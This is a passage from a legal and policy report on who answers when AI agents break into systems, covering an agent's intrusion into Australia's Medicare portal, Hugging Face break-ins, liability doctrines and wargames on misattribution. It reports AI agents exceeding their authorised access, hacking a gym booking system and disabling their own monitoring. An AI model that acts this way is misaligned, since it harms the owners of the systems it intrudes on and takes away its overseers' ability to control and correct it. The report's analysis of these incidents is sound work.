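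That version gives up the main advantage of due diligence, that a state answers only for what it did or failed to do. If Chile's officials regulated brokers badly, Chile could become the legal author of a crime they knew nothing about. A milder version would make the state responsible only for its own negligence, but this is quite close to the duty that Japan and the Netherlands already accept. Governments that reject that duty are unlikely to accept a broader one.

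### The Medicare breach and the United States

OpenAI's intrusion into the Medicare statistics portal is a useful test of the duty because nobody disputes who ran the agent or which state has jurisdiction over the company. The Lowy Institute describes it as a breach of an ally's network by technology that a US company developed and operated. The question is whether the United States failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

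The agent got into the Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the company was then reviewing earlier training and tests in response to the Hugging Face incident. There is no public evidence that any American official knew about the intrusion before OpenAI did, so the United States almost certainly had no actual knowledge of it while it was happening.

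Australia could argue that the United States should have known about the risk. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) repeats a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees had warned, months before the Hugging Face incident, that the company wasn't monitoring its tests properly. But the report concerns what the company knew, which doesn't automatically count as the state's knowledge. The United States could have learned of the problem if it had required laboratories to report such warnings, so the argument depends on whether it had a duty to do so.

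The argument would be much stronger for an intrusion later in the year. OpenAI publicly admitted on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In August, former officials warned that autonomous agents might get into government systems without anyone intending it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*).

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used public data on Census Bureau and Securities and Exchange Commission websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the research lab Transluce also found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. After these incidents, American officials could hardly say that a similar intrusion abroad was unforeseeable.

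The harm in the Medicare case was probably not serious enough either. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived code from the portal directed visitors to an address that required no login. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense. According to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agent made the server carry out instructions and created a file on it, which is more intrusive. But neither account involves lost records or an interrupted service, and the government has found no evidence of access to patient records.

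Australia had to use some resources to investigate and bring in its signals intelligence agency. Stone asked officials how much staff time this had taken and whether other work had to wait, but nobody could say. A claim would be hard to make without even a rough estimate.

#### Capacity and the June export controls

The United States government has more resources than almost any other host state's, and six days before the Medicare intrusion it showed how much power it has over AI developers. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Csernatoni and Pawlak explain that the order required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals,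 including its own employees. In practice, this disabled the models for every customer.

The episode is good evidence that the government can act quickly against a known model from a known company. Washington would have difficulty arguing that it had no influence over what laboratories do.

The order is weaker evidence that officials could have stopped the Medicare agent in June. That agent was internal, so an order against foreign customers' access would not have stopped it. Officials could switch off a model because they knew it existed and wanted it withdrawn, but they apparently had no way of noticing that a test agent had reached a government server in Australia. An emergency order to one company also differs from permanent rules for all companies, which might require legislation.

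#### Duties to test, monitor and report

A duty to test would require laboratories to check, before running an agent, that it can't reach systems it has no reason to access. This seems reasonable for deliberate hacking exercises. The duty fits the Medicare case less well, because the agent had an ordinary research task and needed internet access to do it. Tests of how the agent behaves when a website refuses its requests would have been more useful, though they might not have revealed the problem.

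Monitoring is easier to justify as reasonable, since OpenAI eventually found the intrusion in records it already held. Continuous checks might have found it in hours rather than 54 days, but to prevent it they would have had to interrupt the agent during the brief break-in. The main benefit here would probably have been an earlier warning and fewer later incidents.

A reporting duty would have addressed the clearest failure, which was that OpenAI took another 30 days after its discovery to tell Australia. Stone argues that disclosure should be a legal duty because the companies hold almost all the evidence a victim needs. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, so a government could have introduced such a duty by June. However, the Medicare intrusion might not have met the EU's definition of a serious incident.

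However, Australia had no such duty. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One was to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, and the review also raised options for an offence of failing to prevent harm. It would be awkward for Australia to claim that international law had required the United States to adopt a measure in June that Australia was still considering in November.

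Australia's legal position would also cause difficulties because it covers only internationally wrongful acts. A private company's accident isn't one, since private companies don't owe other states the obligations that such an act breaks. The Tallinn experts included private operations that affect a state's rights and have serious consequences, but Australia would have to adopt that reading and then prove the consequences. Overall, the claim looks weak on knowledge and harm, stronger on capacity, and arguable on measures. The United States would also deny that the duty exists at all.

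### Objections

Most harm from agents will probably be minor. The Lowy Institute mentions an AI assistant that hacked into a gym's booking system, which no government would raise with another. But if each incident falls below the threshold, a state could host thousands of careless agents without breaking the rule. One response is to count cumulative harm, as the judges did for emissions. The comparison isn't exact, because emissions mix in a single atmosphere, while the harm to a gym and the harm to a port are separate. It would work better if a victim state could show that a stream of agents from one country was disrupting its public services. Lowering the threshold would also solve the problem, but a state with many data centres might then be in breach almost every day.

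A poor state may be excused because it can't investigate, which leaves the victim with nobody to hold responsible and gives attackers a reason to rent servers there. If the victim reports the operation and offers technical assistance, the host state has actual knowledge and an easy way to act, so a refusal would be harder to justify. This still depends on the victim noticing the operation. Limited state capacity is less of a problem for agents that use the strongest hosted models, because the companies that provide those models are mostly in countries with capable governments. It is more of a problem for agents on open-weight models, which can run almost anywhere.

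The duty could also encourage surveillance. A government that must know what agents on its territory are doing might inspect network traffic or read people's conversations with AI systems, and an authoritarian government would welcome the excuse. The UN experts tried to rule this out by saying that states need not monitor all activity. But if a state is responsible only for harm it knew about, it can reduce its liability by not looking. A constructive knowledge standard only partly corrects this incentive, since it depends on what the state could have learned from information it was reasonable to collect.

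A reporting duty for AI companies seems the best compromise, because companies already have the logs and would pass on only the incidents. It wouldn't work for an operator that runs its own model and doesn't intend to report anything. Governments could also define "incident" so broadly that they got the logs anyway.

The last objection is that a victim gets little even if it wins. Just Security notes that international law has no central enforcement mechanism and that geopolitical divisions often stop the UN Security Council from acting. It adds that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, while agents may act unpredictably. Australia couldn't simply take the Medicare case to the International Court of Justice, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

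Under the climate opinion, a victim that wants compensation must also show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and its loss. Kenya might find this easier to show if Chile had ignored a specific warning about the broker than if Chile had only passed weak laws.

Even a state that clearly wins its case may wait a long time for payment. In 1949, the court awarded Britain about £844,000 for the Corfu Channel incident, but Albania did not settle the debt until the 1990s, for $2 million. In 1872, arbitrators ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million in gold for failing to stop a private shipyard from supplying the Confederacy with the warship *Alabama*. Britain paid promptly, but the two governments had already signed a treaty that defined the duty and committed them to arbitration.

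## The view that companies and users should answer first

Many lawyers would rather let a victim claim directly, under some country's ordinary law, against whoever built, hosted or deployed the agent, whether or not a state is also responsible. Claims between states can be slow. Albania took more than forty years to settle its debt to Britain over the Corfu Channel incident. These lawyers also expect direct claims to prevent more harm, because a company that has to pay for its agents' break-ins has a reason to test and monitor them.

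Willison (2026), in *AI and Liability*, quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders: "AI agents are agents of the person or organization that deploys them". They were discussing a German ruling that made Google liable for errors in its AI-written search summaries, and argued that a company shouldn't escape liability by replacing human writers with software. The law firm Jones Walker mentions a similar Canadian decision, in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot, rather than the airline, was responsible for what the chatbot had told a customer.

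The principle is easy to apply when a company chose to answer its customers through a chatbot and the answer was wrong, but harder to apply to a break-in that nobody wanted, especially in criminal law.

### Whose intent counts under hacking laws

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking law, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and lets some victims sue for damages. Nobody at OpenAI decided to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI's models did so, and they aren't people whose intentions a court could examine. A court might examine the intent of the engineers who launched the test, the managers who approved it, or the company as a whole, but no court has decided whose intent counts when an agent acts alone. *The OpenAI and Anthropic AI Hacking Sprees* (Newman, 2026) reports that American lawyers and researchers consider such questions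 unanswered in practice.

People who want a prosecution often point to Robert Morris, who in 1988 released a self-copying program that accidentally took down parts of the early internet. A court convicted him under the same law, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026). Morris meant his program to enter computers he had no permission to use, and the appeals court held that prosecutors didn't have to prove he also meant to cause damage. But OpenAI's engineers meant their agents to attack machines inside a test, so they didn't intend even the unauthorized access.

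Law professor Ryan Calo thinks a criminal case would require at least recklessness, meaning that the company would have to be "substantially certain the crime would occur" and go ahead anyway (eNCA, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*). That standard is demanding, and closer to what criminal lawyers usually call knowledge. A laboratory could run a badly isolated hacking test without meeting it, though each escape that becomes public makes ignorance a weaker excuse.

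British law has a similar difficulty. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies only if a person intends to gain access and knows that it is unauthorised. Section 3 is broader, since it covers recklessness about damaging a computer and treats "causing an act to be done" as doing the act. But the firm reads recklessness here as being about the effects of something a person knowingly did to a computer, so section 3 probably wouldn't cover an operator who had no idea that the agent was attacking anything.

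After the Medicare breach, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that a taskforce would consider law enforcement and legislative responses. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) quotes the lawyer Blaine Hattie, who thought it would be very difficult to prove intention or knowledge against a company whose agent did something it had neither directed nor foreseen. Australian federal law lets prosecutors establish a company's intention by showing that its corporate culture tolerated the offence. But an employee, agent or officer must still have carried out the physical act, and legislators were thinking of people when they wrote "agent".

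Services Australia would not say in September whether it would go to the police. The later review of the breach raised the idea of a new offence of failing to prevent harm, which suggests that existing offences looked inadequate.

### Amazon against Perplexity

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, came close to addressing this question in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products off Amazon's site, but Perplexity declined to make the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued, and in March it won a preliminary injunction.

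The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that this arrangement decided the appeal. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person. The judges considered the assistant a tool, so they concluded that the user was the one gaining access and lifted the injunction. They also worried that a broader reading could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

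The freight broker's agent works much like Comet. Its program runs on a machine in Santiago, sends what it reads to the model in Singapore and receives instructions. On the judges' reasoning, the broker gained access to the port's computers and the hosting firm did not. That doesn't settle whether the broker did so intentionally, because Comet's users had asked it to go to Amazon, while the broker never asked its agent to guess a password. A laboratory that runs its own agents on its own servers is in a worse position than Perplexity because there is no separate user.

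The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, points out that they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users, whom Amazon might now pursue instead. Goldman also suspects that a court could treat a supplier as the one gaining access if the supplier did enough for its users, but nobody knows how much would be enough.

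Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The rest of the case is back with the trial court.

### The comparison with an employee

The law professor Gabriel Weil compares OpenAI's agents with its staff. eNCA quotes him as arguing that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face. Under the doctrine of vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired them carefully and told them not to do it. The rule might not cover an employee who hacked a company over a private grudge, but it probably would cover one who did it to complete an assigned test, as the agents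 did.

Courts don't yet apply this rule to software, partly because it makes an employer liable only when an employee has committed a tort, and only someone with a legal duty can commit one. Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* proposes giving agents duties of their own, so that a court could find that an agent had broken one and make the company pay. A court could instead ask whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort, but the Institute dislikes this fiction because it may hide differences between people and AI systems. Either approach would probably work in the port case, because a human who guessed an administrator's password and corrupted a database would plainly have done something wrong.

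In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point to a compromise in Roman law. Slaves weren't legal persons, but people who did business with them could claim against the master. The master owed the full amount if he had ordered the transaction, and otherwise only up to the value of the fund the slave managed. Mukherjee and Chang propose using an AI system's features as evidence about the humans behind it. Its pursuit of goals stands in for intent, its ability to predict consequences for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. In the port case, a court might observe that the agent kept trying after a refusal and had no rule against guessing passwords, then ask whether the developer, the host or the broker was responsible for each of those choices.

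California has taken a smaller step. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a civil case there by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Jones Walker stresses that the statute is narrow. The company can still dispute causation, foreseeability and its share of the fault, and the statute doesn't make it strictly liable.

### California's suit against OpenAI

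On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents. He relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which is interference with rights a community shares. Both claims largely concern what OpenAI told the public and what it failed to do, so the state may not have to prove that anyone intended a break-in. Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

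OpenAI's spokesperson said California's lawsuit seems to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but outsiders can't check. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigation.

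Bonta wants court orders to end the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The suit names two OpenAI entities, so the penalties would total about $400,000 if the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each entity. They could be far higher if the court counted every misled customer. The orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than a $400,000 penalty.

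The court has not ruled on the claims yet. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about Hugging Face. The remedies Bonta seeks wouldn't compensate the victims of the break-ins. Hugging Face could sue for itself, but its chief executive said it wouldn't for now.

### The British statement

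The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement, published on 7 July 2026, remains the most thorough official or semi-official answer on civil liability. It isn't binding, but Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. The final statement covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately, so it would apply to the broker's accident but not to a campaign like the one that used Claude Code.

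Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain. That would protect the French developer in the port example if it couldn't have expected its model to behave this way. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) adds that the final version covers non-delegable duties more fully than the draft. A person can't escape these duties by handing the work to somebody else, so a company that owed one to the port would still owe it after giving the job to an agent.

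These principles are hardest to apply to agents like the broker's, a question the taskforce left open, and HSF Kramer regards vicarious liability for agents as untested in English law. In December, *Just Security* published a less reassuring assessment. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

### Negligence, strict liability and a duty to report

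A victim who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused a foreseeable loss. Calo told Axios that negligence law can push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security, but that norms for reasonable AI safety are still emerging. A claimant might therefore struggle to show which precautions a careful company would have taken. The port could also face a dispute over whether a corrupted database counts as property damage, because negligence law often does not cover purely financial loss.

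Foreseeability is getting easier to prove. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that a defendant only has to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens, and that deployers ought to know about harm from disobedient agents now that incidents have been published. The opacity of AI models may also matter less than people assume. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court could infer fault without examining the car's data.

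Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) compares escaped agents to the water in *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case. A mill owner's reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine, and the mill owner had to pay even though he hadn't been careless. English courts have since limited the rule to foreseeable types of harm and to the use of land, so a judge would have to extend it to cover computers. Australia's highest court absorbed the rule into negligence in 1994.

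Calo doubts that American courts would impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts see AI as socially useful. The choice of rule affects who pays for harm that reasonable care doesn't prevent. Suppose a laboratory's tests lead to ten escapes a year, each costing other people $1 million. Spending $3 million on monitoring would cut the escapes to four. That would prevent $6 million in harm, so a careful laboratory would do it. Under negligence, the laboratory would pay only for the monitoring, and the victims would bear the remaining $4 million. Under strict liability, the laboratory would pay all $7 million.

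If the tests are worth only $5 million to the laboratory, it will keep running them under the negligence rule, even though they cost more than they are worth. Strict liability would make it stop or find a safer way. But suppose the tests also make models safer, which is worth another $4 million to the public. The tests would then be worth running, and strict liability would wrongly discourage them unless someone else helped pay. *Law at the Speed of AI* raises the related worry that strict liability without insurance and better ways to trace agents would make the risk too large for anyone to manage.

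From 9 December 2026, the European Union's new product liability directive will extend strict liability to software, so victims will have to prove a defect but not carelessness. The directive would not help the port, because only individuals can claim under it and it excludes data used for professional purposes.

The purpose of a duty to report is to let victims know they have something to claim for, not to compensate them. Most existing reporting duties fall on the victim. HSF Kramer sets out the European rules: an organisation has 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator about a breach of personal data, and operators of important services must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. Services Australia didn't know about its breach until OpenAI emailed it, so rules like these would have produced no report before then.

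The EU's AI Act, unusually, puts the duty on the model's developer, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Australia may add a reporting duty to the national AI standards it expects in 2027, according to Information Age.

These rules distribute the burden quite differently. The table adds the user, who gives a task to an agent that another company supplies, like a shopper using Comet. The strict liability column is based on a rule that whoever deploys the agent pays, as *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes.

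| | Negligence | Strict liability on the deployer | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Pays if it skipped reasonable tests and the harm was foreseeable | Pays only for agents it deploys itself | Reports serious incidents involving its models |
| Provider | Pays if it ignored clear signs of a break-in | Usually pays nothing | Well placed to report, because it holds the logs |
| Operator | Pays if it gave the agent too much access or failed to supervise it | Pays for everything, and may recover some of it from suppliers | Reports what it finds, which may be very little |
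| User | Pays for careless instructions | Usually pays nothing, unless the user counts as the deployer | Usually none |

The gym booking case tests the last row. According to Axios, an Australian asked an AI agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Because the request was innocent, a negligence rule would probably put the loss on whoever supplied the agent without adequate limits. Under strict liability, who pays would depend on whether "deploying" an agent means supplying it or switching it on. Legislators would need to define the term carefully, since an ordinary person could otherwise owe a large sum for choosing a bad app.

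Lior thinks the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with hosts and deployers paying a share when their choices contribute. This makes sense for hosted models, whose developers can monitor and change them. The French developer can't monitor or change the copy of its model that the broker uses, which weakens the case for making it pay.

### Objections

The most obvious objection is that victims have no practical way to recover damages from many operators. Kenya's courts could probably hear a claim for damage in Kenya, but if the broker had no assets there, the port would need a Chilean court to enforce the judgment. The port would be much less likely to recover anything from a contractor for a foreign intelligence service. It could instead sue a hosting company that does business in Kenya, but that works only if there is a host, and it might make the company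 pay for a customer's conduct that it had no reason to notice. Free Systems' *The Agents are Escaping* predicts that the difficult cases will come from agents that don't belong to a major AI company, because nobody will claim them.

Some operators also can't pay for the harm their agents cause. A small freight business might go bankrupt after destroying a port's database, and a company that expects to go bankrupt anyway has little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance, like that for drivers, would help. Insurers could charge more for agents with broad access, or refuse to cover them. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* already sorts possible accidents, such as one agent on Moltbook telling another about its owner's clients, by the type of policy they would fall under. But someone would have to check that operators are insured, and a person running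 an open-weight model at home could easily ignore the requirement.

The most serious objection seems to be that liability discourages disclosure. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI searched its own records and sent an email. Information Age reports that the company has notified dozens of third parties about its models' activity. A company that expects to pay for each break-in has a reason not to look for them, and to have lawyers edit whatever it finds. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's own publications against it, including its report that internal agents had disabled their monitoring, and other laboratories will have noticed this.

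On the other hand, if Bonta's figures are right, OpenAI kept most of its incidents private before anyone had sued. Voluntary disclosure was incomplete anyway, so the law should probably make concealing incidents more expensive than reporting them. A legislator could set heavy penalties for concealment and lower ones for companies that report promptly, while leaving victims free to claim their actual losses. Similarly, in American aviation, pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run scheme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection doesn't extend to crimes or accidents. Companies would still have an incentive not to look for incidents, so the law would also have to require them to keep and review logs.

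### What a victim state gains

A government can sue over damage to its own computers much as a company can. It doesn't have to show that the operator acted for a state, that international law protects the system, or that the harm reached some threshold of seriousness. It could claim the cost of repairs and investigation, so Australia would at least have to work out how much staff time the Medicare breach took. It can also sue without accusing another government, which matters when the operator is from an allied country.

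A lawsuit can also produce evidence. Many courts can order a defendant to hand over session records, which investigators otherwise get only if the company cooperates. If the port sued the broker and the records showed that a Chilean ministry had asked for the break-in, Kenya would have much of what it needed for a claim against Chile.

But a court hearing the port's claim against the broker would decide only whether the broker owed money. It wouldn't find Chile responsible or give Kenya the right to take countermeasures, and if Kenya tried to add Chile as a defendant, state immunity would usually prevent it. These claims are therefore mostly unavailable when a foreign intelligence service runs the agent itself. Even when a private contractor pays damages, its government might think what the agent copied was worth the money.

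## How dangerous a wrong attribution is

If the Kenyan port authority sues the wrong company, it can drop the case, but a government that retaliates against the wrong state may not be able to undo the damage. Much of the disagreement over attribution is about this risk. Lawyers who defend the effective control test worry that a looser one would cause conflict between states over acts that no government chose. Those who favour a looser test, or a presumption against the accused state, worry more that attackers will escape responsibility. How much weight each worry deserves depends on what governments do when they are unsure or mistaken.

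### Four kinds of mistake

Investigators may blame the wrong operator. Suppose someone steals the freight broker's API key and uses the broker's account to run an attack. The provider suspends the broker, the port sues it, and perhaps a prosecutor charges its staff, while the thief moves on to another stolen key. The mistake harms the broker but is unlikely to cause a conflict between states unless the operator investigators blame works for a government.

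They may also blame the wrong state, as whoever planted the false flags in Olympic Destroyer evidently hoped. The victim might expel diplomats, impose sanctions or hack a country that did nothing. That country would see this as an unprovoked attack and may well retaliate, while the real attacker escapes blame.

A victim can name the right state and still be wrong to think that its government decided anything. If an American laboratory's agent corrupts the port's database and Kenya treats this as an operation by Washington, it might respond with threats or sanctions. These are meant to change a government's mind, but here nobody in the government had made a decision to change. American officials, knowing they had ordered nothing, might take the response for a pretext. A phone call asking them to have the agent stopped and its logs preserved would have done more good. The same mistake is possible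 when the state is legally responsible, for instance because its own cyber command lost control of an agent. (Punishment might still make that state more careful next time.)

Finally, a victim may mistake a real attack for an accident. It then accepts an apology, repairs the damage and perhaps sends the attacker technical evidence for a sham investigation. The attacker learns what the victim can detect and that claiming an accident works. Few governments would have believed that claim before the accidents of 2026.

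A 2015 memo from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warned that unclear responsibility could lead a state to retaliate unduly, or stop it from responding in time and so weaken its ability to deter others. Governments can't fully protect themselves against both errors, because the more readily a government believes in accidents, the easier it is to attack it and call the attack an accident.

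### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the most relevant experiment, an exercise that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran four times from spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played members of a US cabinet-level committee that had to advise the president.

In the first turn, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted much of the country. It had taken over cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had done it. The agents were spreading through the world's computer systems and had begun to take over factories. Their motive was unknown.

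In all four runs, the players' first-turn advice depended on whom they suspected, and they thought the most effective responses ruled each other out. The entries in the table's last column are inferences from the scenario.

| Suspected culprit | What the players favoured | Cost if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war and moving to pre-empt China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | A confrontation with a nuclear power that did nothing and whose help the US may need |
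| Terrorists | A broad international coalition, preferably including China | If China did it, the attacker is inside the coalition |
| A rogue AI agent | Rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks | If China did it, the US has shared its defences with the attacker |

The second turn revealed that a rogue agent was responsible, which made the mistake in the first row the most damaging. Players in every run said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against a rogue agent, and the United States could hardly ask for China's help while mobilising against it.

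The players therefore also looked for responses that would make sense whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" options. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. An innocent state has little reason to object to these measures.

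These measures have drawbacks, however. The players wanted to shut down vulnerable systems but didn't know which ones, whether the government could do it, or how much the shutdown would hurt the economy. They also asked for ways to deter hostile states from taking advantage of the crisis, but moving warships for that purpose could easily look like an accusation to the state being warned.

Fear of another attack also pushed the players towards more aggressive responses. This is especially worrying with AI agents, because a victim who sees one can't easily tell how many more there are.

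### Who votes for war on weak evidence

*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, 2025) describes three games with a similar format, run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Senior people from government, industry, universities and think tanks again played the president's advisers. The suspect and the level of confidence in the attribution differed in each game. At the end, the organisers asked the players whether the United States was at war.

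| Suspect | Attack | Deaths | Confidence in attribution | "At war" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Winter blackout across major cities | A handful, indirectly | Very low | 6 of 10 |
| China | Poisoned water supply in Chicago | Tens | Low | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | Breach of the Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | 8 of 9 |

Uncertainty mostly slowed the players down. In the Russia game, one security company blamed the Russian government with high confidence, another suspected activist hackers, possibly in Romania, and the NSA hadn't reached a conclusion. Some players wanted to name Russia anyway, since waiting might invite another attack. Others thought there was little they could do that day. The players discussed fairly limited military steps, such as targeting Russian mercenaries in Africa or sending more troops to Poland, and some opposed even those as likely to cause a miscalculation.

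Still, six of ten players thought the country was at war with Russia when its intelligence agencies couldn't say who had attacked it. According to Harding, they were influenced by Russia's renewed offensive against Ukraine. In the China game, players argued less over who had poisoned the water once Taiwan was blockaded. In both games, players used the wider crisis to fill gaps in the evidence. This is reasonable up to a point, because a state about to invade its neighbour has a motive to distract Washington with an attack, but anyone who wants Washington to blame that state also has a motive to attack.

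Most players in all three games also said that the attacker's intent didn't matter. One player in the Iran game said, "I care about changing their risk calculus." But if the attack was an accident, there may have been no calculation to change. The organisers had expected more questions about intent. The players' lack of interest in it is probably the most troubling result for anyone who fears that a government will mistake an accident for an attack.

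The games could not show what happens when players blame an innocent state, because in the full scenarios the obvious suspect was guilty every time. They also could not show why the Iran players were so quick to choose military force. The Iran game had the most deaths, the firmest attribution and the weakest opponent, and any of these could explain it. Harding would like to run 30 to 40 more games to separate their effects.

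*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that RAND and its partners ran with 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional model backed by the government, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials knew what sort of culprit they faced, so the exercises provide little evidence about wrong attribution. But they spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and they had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. A government trying to tell an accident from an attack would also have to rely on the developer, which would have even more reason to present its own conduct favourably.

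In July 2026, members of two US House committees played against an AI agent that stood in for Beijing in an imagined crisis over Taiwan. CSIS's *Red Kraken* explains that the organisers had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese operations. The agent first disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days, and by the third move it was targeting the data and software that the Americans used to plan shipments. China benefited from the delay while Washington worked out whether it was seeing a signal, preparations for war or the start of an attack. A plausible story about a runaway agent could add days to that delay. But an American think tank built the agent, so its choices are evidence of how Americans expect China to behave more than of what China would do.

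### How far to trust a room of a dozen people

Small exercises are good at revealing questions that people forget to ask and options that conflict, but they are poor evidence of how likely anything is. Even if the four RAND groups were a random sample and had all made the same choice, the result would show with 95% confidence only that at least 47% of such groups would make it. The six votes out of ten in the Russia game are compatible with anywhere from about 26% to 88% of similar players voting the same way. Those players had also argued with each other in one room, so their votes weren't independent.

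The players also differed from real decision-makers. Of the 50 people in RAND's four runs, 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts. The third run had only one official. Players in a two-hour game don't face the consequences of a war, and they can't call a real Chinese counterpart who might reassure them. The designers also chose to emphasise the loss of control over AI, so the game's use of a rogue agent as the culprit is not evidence of how likely such an event is.

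Large experimental games avoid some of these problems. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports on Tantalus, a game that 1,090 people played in 394 sessions. Each player chooses an action, receives any threats from the other players, and may then change course before the action takes effect, so researchers can see attacks that players planned and then abandoned. Threats worked about as well against a planned cyberattack as against a conventional one, yet players who faced possible cyber operations made threats far less often. They seemed to regard such operations as inevitable, which would point towards too little response more than too much.

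*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports another large study, in which 580 players faced a crisis that combined cyber operations with nuclear weapons. Players' overconfidence in their own hacking abilities was a greater danger than uncertainty about their own vulnerabilities, which didn't push them into striking first. If the same is true of attribution, a government that is wrongly sure who caused the harm is more dangerous than one that knows it is guessing.

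Neither study presented its players with an accident. Threats in Tantalus could work because someone had planned every attack. Booth and Reddie also accept that a game may not predict how real policymakers behave, but they point out that the alternative is often no data.

### The Chinese ship

The closest publicly known real event involved an intelligence report, not hacking. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

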